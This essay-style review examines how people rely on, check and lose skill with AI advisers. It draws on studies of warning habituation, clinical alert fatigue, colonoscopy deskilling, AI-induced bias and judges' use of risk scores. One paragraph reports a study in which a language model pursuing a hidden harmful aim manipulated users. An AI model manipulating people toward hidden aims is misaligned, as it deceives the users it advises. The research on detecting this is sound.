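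A simple calculation shows when checking is worthwhile. A check is useful only if the adviser is wrong and the person notices, so she should check when:

detection rate × error rate × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose the clerk catches 90% of the errors in the entries she checks, each missed error costs 200, and each check costs 5 in working time. Checking saves money only if the adviser's error rate is above 5 / (0.9 × 200), or about 2.8%. She should check an adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, but not one that is wrong 1% of the time.

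| Per 1,000 entries | Adviser wrong 5% of the time | Adviser wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of each check | 9.00 | 1.80 |
| Best policy | Check everything | Check nothing |
| Errors made | 50 | 10 |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of checking | 5,000 | 0 |
| Loss from missed errors | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Total cost | 6,000 | 2,000 |

With the better adviser, twice as many errors get through, but the total cost is a third as much. Checking everything would have cost 5,000 and prevented about nine of the ten errors, saving 1,800. An auditor who found the ten errors and learned that the clerk had checked nothing might well call her complacent, even though checking would have cost more than it saved.

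The clerk can still check too little if she doesn't bear the full loss from a missed error. If a missed error costs her employer 200 but costs her only 50, checking the worse adviser is worth 2.25 to her, and she will skip it even though her employer would want her to do it. Her detection rate may also fall, for example if she loses the skill of reading invoices unaided. If it fell from 90% to 50%, checking the worse adviser would only just break even, even if she bore the full loss.

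The adviser's error rate can also change without her knowing. Suppose an update by its maker raises the better adviser's error rate from 1% to 4%. Each check is now worth 7.20, so she should start checking again, but she has stopped collecting the evidence she would need to notice the change. She could keep checking a random 50 entries in every 1,000, at a cost of 250. She would find at least one error 84% of the time if the error rate was 4%, and 36% if it was 1%. Finding one error would be a reason to check more entries, but it wouldn't prove that the adviser had got worse.

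### When the adviser gets worse

People do notice when advice gets much worse. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 131 people sort 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out, while others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers set its accuracy. It was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images, then about 75%, 60% and 45% in three blocks of 24, and then 90% for the last 72.

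As the advice got worse, participants reported less trust and more distrust. (The paper's abstract describes the opposite change, but its results section and a Paderborn University press release, *AI study shows*, both report a fall in trust.) The ratings did not change substantially after the block with 75% accuracy, although the adviser made errors two and a half times as often as before. They changed only after the next two blocks, and did not return to their original levels when the advice improved.

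Peters and Scharlau also measured performance with d′, a statistic for how well someone can tell two categories apart, where zero means guessing. The average was 0.95 when people worked alone. With advice, it was about 2.0 before the fall in quality, 1.3 to 1.4 during it, and 2.0 again afterwards. Trust was still lower at the end, but people benefited as much from the advice as they had at the start.

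They also showed some discernment. When the advice differed from the answer they had given alone, they switched to it 74% of the time if it was right and 35% if it was wrong. They had given their first answers on another day, so they might have made some of those switches without the advice. People who reported more trust gained more from correct advice and lost more from wrong advice, so their trust seems to have reflected how much they relied on the adviser in general.

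#### Telling people to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning would help. They told everyone that the AI was good at the task but might make some errors. They told one group to use its classifications and the other to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. The second group also read that some errors could be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest.

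The warning did not help. Compared with working alone, people's d′ improved by 0.85 with the warning and by 0.89 without it. Those who had read the warning gained less from correct advice, and the evidence that they lost less from wrong advice was weak. The researchers ran both image tasks in the laboratory and online, and people did better with the warning in only one of the four experiments. The differences are so small that they are better evidence that the warning was useless than that it was harmful.

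This may be because, in the checking formula, a warning can raise someone's estimate of the error rate but raises her detection rate only if it also helps her recognise errors. Errors don't seem to be obvious either. In a follow-up experiment, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2025) found that people's attentional capacity was lower after the AI misclassified an image than after it classified one correctly, but this didn't appear to help them judge the classifications.

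These results matter for chatbots, which often carry a notice that their answers may contain mistakes. Peters and Scharlau cite two studies from 2024 that tested such notices with large language models. In one, a disclaimer shown before the conversation did not change users' attitudes to the model's answers. In the other, a disclaimer reduced over-reliance, perhaps because it stayed on the screen throughout. But regular users will see a permanent notice thousands of times, so its effect may fade.

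### How repeated warnings lose their effect

People can begin to habituate to warnings almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further with each repetition. Neuroscientists call this repetition suppression (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020, *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*). Such a fast drop is unlikely to come from consciously deciding that the warning is worthless, though a brain scan alone can't show whether someone will obey the warning.

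Those researchers and their colleagues later found the same pattern over a five-day working week in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs* (Vance, Kirwan et al., 2017). They concluded that single-session studies, which the field relies on, are a reasonable guide to habituation over several days.

*Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) combined five days of brain scans and eye tracking with a three-week field experiment. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered between days. This recovery helps distinguish habituation from learning, because someone who had concluded on Monday that a warning was useless would probably still think so on Tuesday.

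In the field experiment, people saw warnings about privacy permissions as they installed apps on their phones. They heeded the warnings substantially less often over the three weeks. Some people received "polymorphic" warnings, whose appearance kept changing, and their adherence fell much more slowly and was still high at the end. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), the university's announcement of the study, reports that such changes increased attention and adherence by 20%. A new appearance adds no information about the risk, so its effect is hard to explain if people ignored the warnings only because they judged them uninformative. Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes too.

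Warnings about AI persuasion have so far been tested under easier conditions than long use. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a large language model that was pursuing a harmful hidden aim. Some saw labels during the conversation that identified and explained the model's manipulative tactics, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim. Each person had only one conversation, so the study can't show whether people would still read the labels in their hundredth. The 12 people who tried a prototype in earlier interviews rarely opened a permanent side panel listing every tactic, and they saw little point in labels that told them what they already knew.

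### Alerts in hospitals and clinics

Doctors see many more alerts than the people in these experiments did. Electronic health records show them warnings about drug interactions and reminders about overdue tests, and often repeat the same message at the next visit. Hospitals blame "alert fatigue" when doctors override most of these messages, but the term covers several possible causes.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two possible explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. One was overload, in which clinicians have too much work and too many uninformative alerts to sort through. The other was desensitisation, in which they respond less and less to the same alert over time. If desensitisation was responsible, clinicians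 should have accepted a new reminder often at first and then less often as the months passed.

That decline did not appear. Clinicians were instead 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one in a visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. About a third of reminders and a quarter of drug alerts repeated one that the clinician had already received about the same patient within the year.

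These results look more like selective attention than habituation. A doctor who considered a reminder about a patient in March and rejected it has good reason to dismiss the same reminder in May. The effect of several reminders arriving at once is more worrying, because doctors are then more likely to miss a useful one. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways, such as having sicker patients.

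False alarms give hospital staff another reason to stop responding. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear. Thirty studies found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. When many alarms were false or called for no action, staff sometimes ignored them, including alarms that could mean a patient was getting worse, and in some cases switched the alarms off.

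Interviews with hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) show that this can be deliberate. Clinicians quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. Some felt less fatigue from useless alerts than from useful ones because they had stopped relying on the useless ones. These clinicians had learned from the alerts' record, much as people in the forecasting experiments learned from an algorithm's errors.

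### Ignoring warnings and approving advice

When people click past a message without reading it, the adviser's influence can weaken or grow, depending on what the click does. A doctor who dismisses a medical record's warning against a prescription has rejected the advice, while a programmer who clicks "approve" without reading a coding agent's proposed command has accepted it. Both effects occurred in the phone experiment, because users who stopped heeding the permission warnings also granted the apps' requests.

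The evidence for habituation is more direct for warnings than for advice. The brain scans used the same images repeatedly, while an AI adviser's text is different each time, which might slow habituation as polymorphic warnings did. But people may still habituate to the approval button, the layout and the confident tone, which stay much the same. The monitoring experiments show that people miss the failures of a system they have come to rely on, but limited attention can explain those results without habituation.

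The right remedy depends on why people skip checks. If reviewers of AI-written code are short of time, redesigning the approval screen won't give them more. If they have seen the screen so often that they no longer pay attention to it, extra time may not help. Asking for approval less often could help in both cases, as long as the designers can tell in advance which actions are risky enough to need approval.

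## What regular assistance does to independent judgement

A reviewer who can no longer judge the work herself will miss an adviser's errors even if she has plenty of time and reads every line. Deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided after doing it with assistance, can therefore make people rely more on an adviser without trusting it more.

Suppose a user answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and knows that her adviser gets 65% right. If their mistakes are unrelated, she is right in 56% of their disagreements and should keep her answer. If her own accuracy falls to 60%, she is right in only 45% of them and should defer to the adviser, even though her opinion of it hasn't changed.

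Like the accounts clerk whose detection rate fell, a regular user of an AI adviser has less reason to check its work, and loses some practice with every check they skip. They may not notice the loss. De Jong cites an experiment in which large language models improved people's performance but made them overconfident about their own accuracy.

Assistance could also improve independent judgement. People learn many skills by studying correct answers, and an adviser that is usually right provides them regularly. Researchers have to test people without the adviser to find out which effect is larger.

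### A month of help with spotting fake news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four headline-image pairs were real or fake. They then discussed each pair with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. The chatbot searched the web and argued for the correct answer. Finally, participants judged four new pairs alone. Half the pairs were fake.

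The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points (22 in the first session, 15 in the second and 26 in the third). When participants started with a wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But on the new items they judged alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks on fake items and hardly changed on real ones.

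If participants had lost a skill, they should also have done worse at the start of the later sessions, before the chatbot helped them. Their accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the difference could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper decline after the conversations came partly from short-term dependency or fatigue, and that people recovered somewhat between sessions.

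The study can't separate those explanations because it had no control group doing the same task without a chatbot. People might have become bored or careless by the end of a third 40-minute session anyway. The later items may also have been harder. The researchers spread 49 items across the study and don't report matching them for difficulty. Their statistical test allowed for differences between people but not between items. In each session, each person judged only two new fakes on their own, so a few unusually convincing pictures in the last session could explain much of the fall.

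The sample was also small and selective. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The study is stronger evidence that people learned little from a month of accurate help than that they lost a skill.

#### More agreement with the chatbot

Participants' agreement with the chatbot, measured by searching their messages for phrases such as "that makes sense", rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4. A similar measure of independent thinking stayed at 6–7%. The rise in agreement was not necessarily over-reliance. The researchers had removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong in testing, so its advice was almost always right and agreeing with it more often was sensible.

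The researchers also sorted participants into five types by what they wrote about the experience. Eighteen became more convinced that the AI had taught them to spot fakes, while unaided accuracy in the whole sample was falling. Another 14 became more dependent and 8 more sceptical. The paper quotes one participant as an example of both dependence and scepticism. In week 4, this person wrote that the chatbot hadn't taught them much and that they had been "fairly passive" while it checked the stories. Both labels fit because someone can think less of an adviser and still leave more of the work to it.

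### Colonoscopy with and without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI systems that mark suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well doctors found adenomas without such a system before and after four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

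In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), said doctors might have missed more because they were busier. Osmani also questioned whether such experienced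 doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits.

The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before the AI was introduced, although an earlier randomised trial had found that this system raised detection by about a fifth. A change in patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI, even if doctors had lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that such trials may overstate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them do worse on their unaided cases. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as they would if those rates had been high partly by luck.

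Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the decline but doubt that it is a loss. In a published response, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, they call it "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who can count on AI to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about the growths they find. The shift becomes dangerous if the AI fails and nobody has kept up the old skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that trials must show whether the effect is real.

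#### Later studies

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth at least 5 mm across.

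| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the less experienced doctors. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point, and the apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared when the researchers allowed for differences between doctors. The study was large enough to show that a loss as big as the Polish one was unlikely. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before, while the Polish estimate was 31% lower. However, the Norwegian measure left out the smallest growths, which a less attentive doctor might miss first, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

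Pedersen and colleagues think the difference may be due to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore be temporary.

A Japanese study makes that explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre where half the examination rooms had AI. The doctors worked both with and without it for three years, and their unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better at finding them without AI, while the others showed no significant change. In *Reply to Henry and East* (February 2026), Okumura's group suggests that the better doctors may have learned from the AI. But the study did not assign patients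 at random, and doctors can also improve through three years of ordinary practice.

These studies suggest that experienced doctors are unlikely to suffer a lasting loss of skill over these periods. If the Polish decline was real, a change in attention is a more plausible cause. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. Doctors could carry that habit over to days when it is off.

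### Learning an adviser's mistakes

People can also learn an adviser's errors. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had volunteers classify images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to whether dark or light cells were more common. People working alone made few mistakes. Some participants also saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. These were correct for every type of sample except those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, for which they were always wrong. The table shows how often people misclassified those samples in two of the experiments, which had 199 and 197 participants.

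| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, people who had used the AI still made its mistake more than three times as often as people who had worked alone, even after the AI was removed. They also showed its bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the AI had never given advice. They classified an average of 2.9 out of 5 in line with that bias, compared with 2.2 among the others.

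The last row of the table is evidence against the idea that practice protects people. That group had just classified 40 samples alone and got almost all of them right, but once the AI started helping, they made its mistake as often as people who hadn't practised. Noticing the AI's errors didn't prevent this either, since 81% of participants in the third experiment said they had seen it make mistakes.

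The unaided phase immediately followed the assisted one, so these experiments can't show whether the bias would last until the next day. Some participants may have learned a wrong rule, while others may only have been slow to start looking carefully again.

#### Bias that grows with repetition

In the tissue task, participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants answered first. They saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad and half happy, but earlier participants had called 53% of the sets sad. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this slight bias and called 65% sad.

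New participants first did the task alone and called 49.9% of the sets of faces sad. In each of 300 more trials, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it in about a third of the disagreements. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's also shifted, although each set of faces was new. They called 50.7% of the sets sad in the first block of trials with the AI and 61.4% in the last.

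Participants who saw other people's answers did not become more biased. Those who saw the AI's answers did become more biased, though less so if they believed the answers came from a person. Glickman and Sharot attribute the AI's greater influence partly to how people regard AI and partly to its consistency, which makes its bias easier to learn than a person's. They also point out that the same process can improve people's judgements when the AI is accurate.

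This kind of learning can make people look more resistant than they are. Suppose an adviser says 140, and a user moves from 100 to 130, which gives a weight on advice of 0.75. After months with that adviser, she might start at 120 and still finish at 130. Her weight on advice would then fall to 0.5 because the adviser had already influenced her starting point. Credit analysts' first estimates have also moved towards an AI's over time, so this problem can affect measurements in real workplaces. To detect it, researchers need estimates from before people first used the adviser, or from a similar group that never used it.

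#### Warnings about bias

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings could stop people from learning the AI's mistakes in the same tissue task. In one experiment, people told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its errors and to repeat them later than people told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who read it and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

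These warnings may have worked better than the one Peters and Scharlau tested because errors in the tissue task were easier to recognise, since anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common. Deskilling would make warnings less effective by making errors harder to recognise. Unlike inoculation, which uses weakened examples to prepare people for persuasion, these warnings gave people no practice in recognising errors.

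### What separates learning from dependence

Chess players have used computers for years to find their mistakes. In *Who Benefits from AI?* (2026), Riedl and Bogert tracked players' use of AI feedback over time. According to de Jong's summary, players improved or stagnated depending on how they chose to use the feedback, so access to a strong adviser was not enough to ensure improvement. De Jong also cites a study in which doctors with access to a large language model did not reason better about diagnoses, although the model alone outperformed them.

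Chess encourages learning partly because players have to make their own moves. Using a computer during a game is normally cheating, so players choose their moves before they see the computer's analysis and can compare the two afterwards. But the face experiment shows that answering first isn't enough if the adviser is biased. Its participants always answered first and still learned the AI's bias. They also needed a way to find out which answer was correct, which the forecasters in earlier experiments had because they saw the results.

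Getting people to make a real attempt can also be hard. Some systems withhold the AI's suggestion until the user has thought about the problem, a technique called cognitive forcing. De Jong reports that this reduces over-reliance on average, but mostly among people who enjoy effortful thinking. In another study, people made the effort when they felt able to solve the problem and relied on the AI when they didn't. People who have already lost a skill may therefore benefit least from a chance to use it.

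The fake-news study suggests that reading an adviser's reasons isn't enough to teach people to find such reasons themselves. The chatbot gave participants evidence in every session, but they got no better at judging new items. They did better alone on fake items after conversations in which the chatbot had asked them guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29), which might mean that working out the reasons helps people learn. However, guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before the conversations, so the chatbot may have asked more of them when talking to people who were already good at the task. De Jong adds that people may come to depend on such questions too, and stop reflecting when nobody prompts them.

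Regular practice without AI is the most direct way to keep a skill. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule work or simulations with the AI switched off, and separately track doctors' performance with and without it. Separate records would at least reveal a decline that good results with AI could hide. But the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced. If their decline was real, simply alternating between working with and without AI did not prevent it.

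One reason may be that doctors who overlook a growth usually don't find out. They would probably learn more from unaided practice if someone, or the AI, then checked the same images and showed them what they had missed.

Practising without AI on real patients also deprives them of any benefit it would have brought. In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so their patients would have lost little. Less experienced doctors found a growth in about eight more patients per 100 when the AI was on. These doctors still have the most to learn from working without AI, but their patients would lose the most while they practised, which is a good reason to start with simulations.

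## How professionals follow or overrule algorithms over months and years

At work, people may use the same adviser for years, and their decisions affect their colleagues, careers and reputations. Workplace studies therefore cover longer periods than most experiments, but researchers rarely control how good the advice is or who receives it. Studies of credit rating fall between workplace studies and experiments because they spread a realistic task with known answers over several sessions.

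### First estimates that move towards the AI's

*When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports two main studies and four supplementary ones. In each, people rated companies' creditworthiness over three sessions, with advice from an AI that was more accurate than they were. An earlier paper from the same group, *When Can AI Reduce Individuals' Anchoring Bias and Enhance Decision Accuracy?* (Lee, Woo and colleagues), describes two similar experiments with 257 business students in South Korea, who rated 30 companies on a 20-category scale over about two months. For each company, the students read 18 facts, such as its annual sales, and made a first estimate, then saw the AI's rating and chose whether to change their own. More accurate students earned more money.

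Over the three sessions of the 2025 studies, people's first estimates moved closer to the AI's and became more accurate. But people stayed close to those first estimates after seeing the AI's, a tendency called anchoring. They were more likely to change an estimate when the AI's was far from it, but those who did moved a smaller share of the distance. In the earlier experiments, students changed only a third of their ratings. *The Confidence Equation*, the researchers' summary for the Journal of Management Studies, reports broadly similar results for full-time employees and adds that people favoured their own estimates slightly more when the advice came from a human than from an AI.

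#### Learning or imitation

The rise in accuracy doesn't show whether people had learned to rate companies or to predict the AI's advice. Because the AI was better than they were, either would have made them more accurate.

The earlier experiments provide some evidence that students imitated the AI. Among students who saw only the 18 facts, the gap between their first estimate and the AI's shrank by about 0.04 of a category with each rating, or 0.4 over a session of ten. This figure describes change within a session, because the statistical model accounted separately for differences between sessions. Students found out how well they had done only after a session ended, so they were moving towards the AI without knowing whether it was right about those companies. However, for about half the students the AI also learned from users' estimates, so some of the convergence may have come from the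 AI moving towards them.

Other students also saw each company's rating from the previous year. Within a session, the gap between their first estimates and the AI's grew by about 0.08 of a category with each rating they made. A second source of evidence may help people keep an independent view. But people in the 2025 studies moved further towards the AI's advice when the extra information was close to it, so a second source can also increase the AI's influence. Moving further would be a mistake if the advice and the extra information both came from the same faulty accounts.

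Imitating a better adviser improves a person's own ratings, but it can make her less useful as a second opinion. Suppose that a bank averages an analyst's ratings with an AI's. If their typical errors are a and b, and the correlation between those errors is ρ, then:

typical error of the average = ½ √(a² + b² + 2ρab)

The AI in the Korean experiments had a typical error of about 2.5 categories. The analyst's figures below are invented.

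| | Analyst's error | AI's error | Correlation | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.2 |
| After a year | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The analyst has become more accurate, but the bank's combined ratings have become worse, because she now makes many of the same mistakes as the AI. If she had reached 2.8 without copying those mistakes, the combined error would have fallen to 1.9. The bank could tell which had happened by checking how she rates companies that the AI gets wrong.

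### Store managers who delegate more or withdraw

The credit studies mostly describe average changes, but researchers who followed 875 store managers found differences between individuals. The managers repeatedly decided whether to delegate tasks to an AI system. Those who recognised the AI's ability were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others tended to reduce its role.

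The researchers could see what managers delegated but not how willing they were to delegate, so they used a hidden Markov model. This kind of model assumes that each person is in one of a few unobserved states, such as "willing" or "reluctant", and that each state makes some choices more likely than others. It uses a series of choices to estimate the most probable states and how often people switch between them.

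Suppose that willing managers delegate 90% of the time and reluctant ones 20%, and that a new manager is equally likely to be either. If she delegates once, the chance that she is willing rises to 82%, and after a second time it rises to 95%. If she then refuses once, it falls only to 72%, ignoring the possibility that she has switched between willing and reluctant. The model can therefore distinguish a single refusal from a lasting change of mind. But it sorts people into a limited number of states even if their willingness varies smoothly, and the researchers call the polarisation "potential".

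They attribute the split to a feedback loop. Managers' opinions of the AI's performance affect how willing they are to delegate, and their willingness then affects how they judge the AI. A little luck could start this process. For example, two managers might each expect to be right 75% of the time and delegate only if they think the AI does better. Both start with a mental tally of eight right answers and two wrong ones for the AI, or 80%. The first manager's AI gets its next decision right, which raises her estimate to 82%, so she keeps delegating. The second manager's AI gets it wrong, which lowers her estimate to 73%, so she stops. If the AI is actually right 85% of the time, only the first manager is likely to find out.

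People can also come to differ in how much they delegate without any luck or learning. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a rational worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how much effort to spend checking the result. In the model, arbitrarily small differences between workers can lead to sharply different behaviour, because the best choice can flip at a threshold. A worker who gains slightly by delegating may hand over every task, while a colleague who loses slightly by it hands over none.

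Store managers who were more willing to delegate to the system also tended to perform better. Managers chose how much to delegate, so delegating may not have caused their success. Better managers may have been quicker to recognise a good system, or the system may have suited some stores more than others.

### Logistics planners who trust a system they know is flawed

People can also keep relying on a system whose faults they know well. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports the Eindhoven interviews with logistics experts who had used an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. They clearly described its imperfections but had still come to trust it.

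The company's frequent efforts to improve the system disrupted that trust, because they left the experts with less control and a poorer understanding of how it worked. In the call-centre experiment, by contrast, an algorithm with shrinking errors kept most of its influence, but participants there only had to notice that the forecasts were getting better. A planner who has worked out that the system allows too little time for unloading at one depot can add 20 minutes herself. If an update corrects the fault without her knowledge, she will then allow 20 minutes too much.

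The experts also overrode decisions they accepted as correct, to protect their colleagues' well-being. A planner might reject the most efficient schedule because it gives the same driver another late finish. Anyone counting her overrides would conclude that she distrusted the system, even though she accepted its calculations.

Because the experts were looking back, they may have made the growth of trust sound smoother than it was. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, the dissertation that includes the interviews, also reports a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks. It concludes that people became more tolerant of an AI's errors as they got to know it, and that this tolerance may not always be appropriate. It also found that early experiences could anchor people's behaviour, so that they relied on a system too much or too little for a time.

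### Judges who went back to their old ways

In many US courts, judges receive a score that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Most of the tools that produce these scores are much simpler than modern AI systems, and some only add up points for factors such as previous convictions. But judges have used them long enough to show what can happen to an algorithm's influence over several years.

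In June 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider such a score when deciding whether defendants had to pay money to leave jail before trial. A study by law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020), found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways."

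The scores may not have caused most of the initial change. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, points out that Kentucky judges could already see defendants' risk levels before the new law. The law added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The share of those defendants who did not have to pay rose 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants, who received no such recommendation.

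Some judges may have started looking at the risk levels only because the law required it. Albright estimates that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusts for the rest. The recommendation alone still made lenient decisions 30–40% more common for defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. It also made a difference of about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, and whose scores gave judges little information that wasn't already obvious.

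Virginia courts began using risk scores in the early 2000s when sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. The scores were meant to help judges keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off for a recommendation against jail or prison. Those who narrowly qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still rejected more than half of these recommendations, and they appeared to use the scores less over time.

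Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. One reason was that the tool rated young defendants as high-risk because of their age, but judges, who traditionally see young people as less to blame for their crimes, were often lenient towards them. The scores raised young defendants' chances of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points.

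*Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that Pennsylvania judges had overwhelmingly ignored the recommendations of the state's sentencing tool since its introduction in 2020, so the tool had little influence to lose. The paper argues that individual judges' distrust can't explain this. A survey in *Judging Risk* found judges elsewhere divided over the use of risk scores in sentencing.

### Retail managers who overrule price recommendations

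Retail managers often resist algorithms too, but some studies have found ways to change this. The fashion retailer Zara uses software that recommends how far to cut prices in clearance sales, and lets its managers overrule it. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied the managers' decisions over seven clearance campaigns. They argue that a lack of trust in such tools leads users to prefer carrying on as before, which is known as status quo bias.

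Managers followed the software more closely after Zara gave them revenue feedback that was easier to interpret. The company did not have to make structural changes to the software's calculations. According to IESE Business School, where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca teaches, the feedback worked on the managers who had ignored the tool most. Some of them would probably have moved closer to the average anyway, as people with extreme results tend to do. In countries where Zara owned its stores, managers had already started considering the new measure themselves, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that they followed the recommendations only slightly more than before.

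The Zara results suggest that people who have stopped relying on an algorithm can come to rely on it again. They also suggest that experience alone may not be enough to bring them back, since the managers who ignored the tool most had been free to use it all along.

### Why influence lasts in some jobs and fades in others

#### Who takes the blame

Albright attributes the Kentucky results to the protection from blame that recommendations give judges. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public may blame her, but the people who designed the recommendation share the responsibility if she was following it. This would explain why the recommendation influenced judges even when the score contained no new information.

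A result from Virginia fits the same explanation. The state also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, and only for those at high risk. Sentences for sex offenders nevertheless became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that low scores may have given judges political cover to be lenient. Many of the judges they interviewed said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

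The wish to avoid blame explains less well why the influence faded, because a Kentucky judge who released a defendant in 2016 could presumably still have pointed to the recommendation. Over the years, judges may have found that nobody objected when they overruled it, or that it protected them less than they had hoped, but the decline doesn't show which.

#### Whether people can see the results

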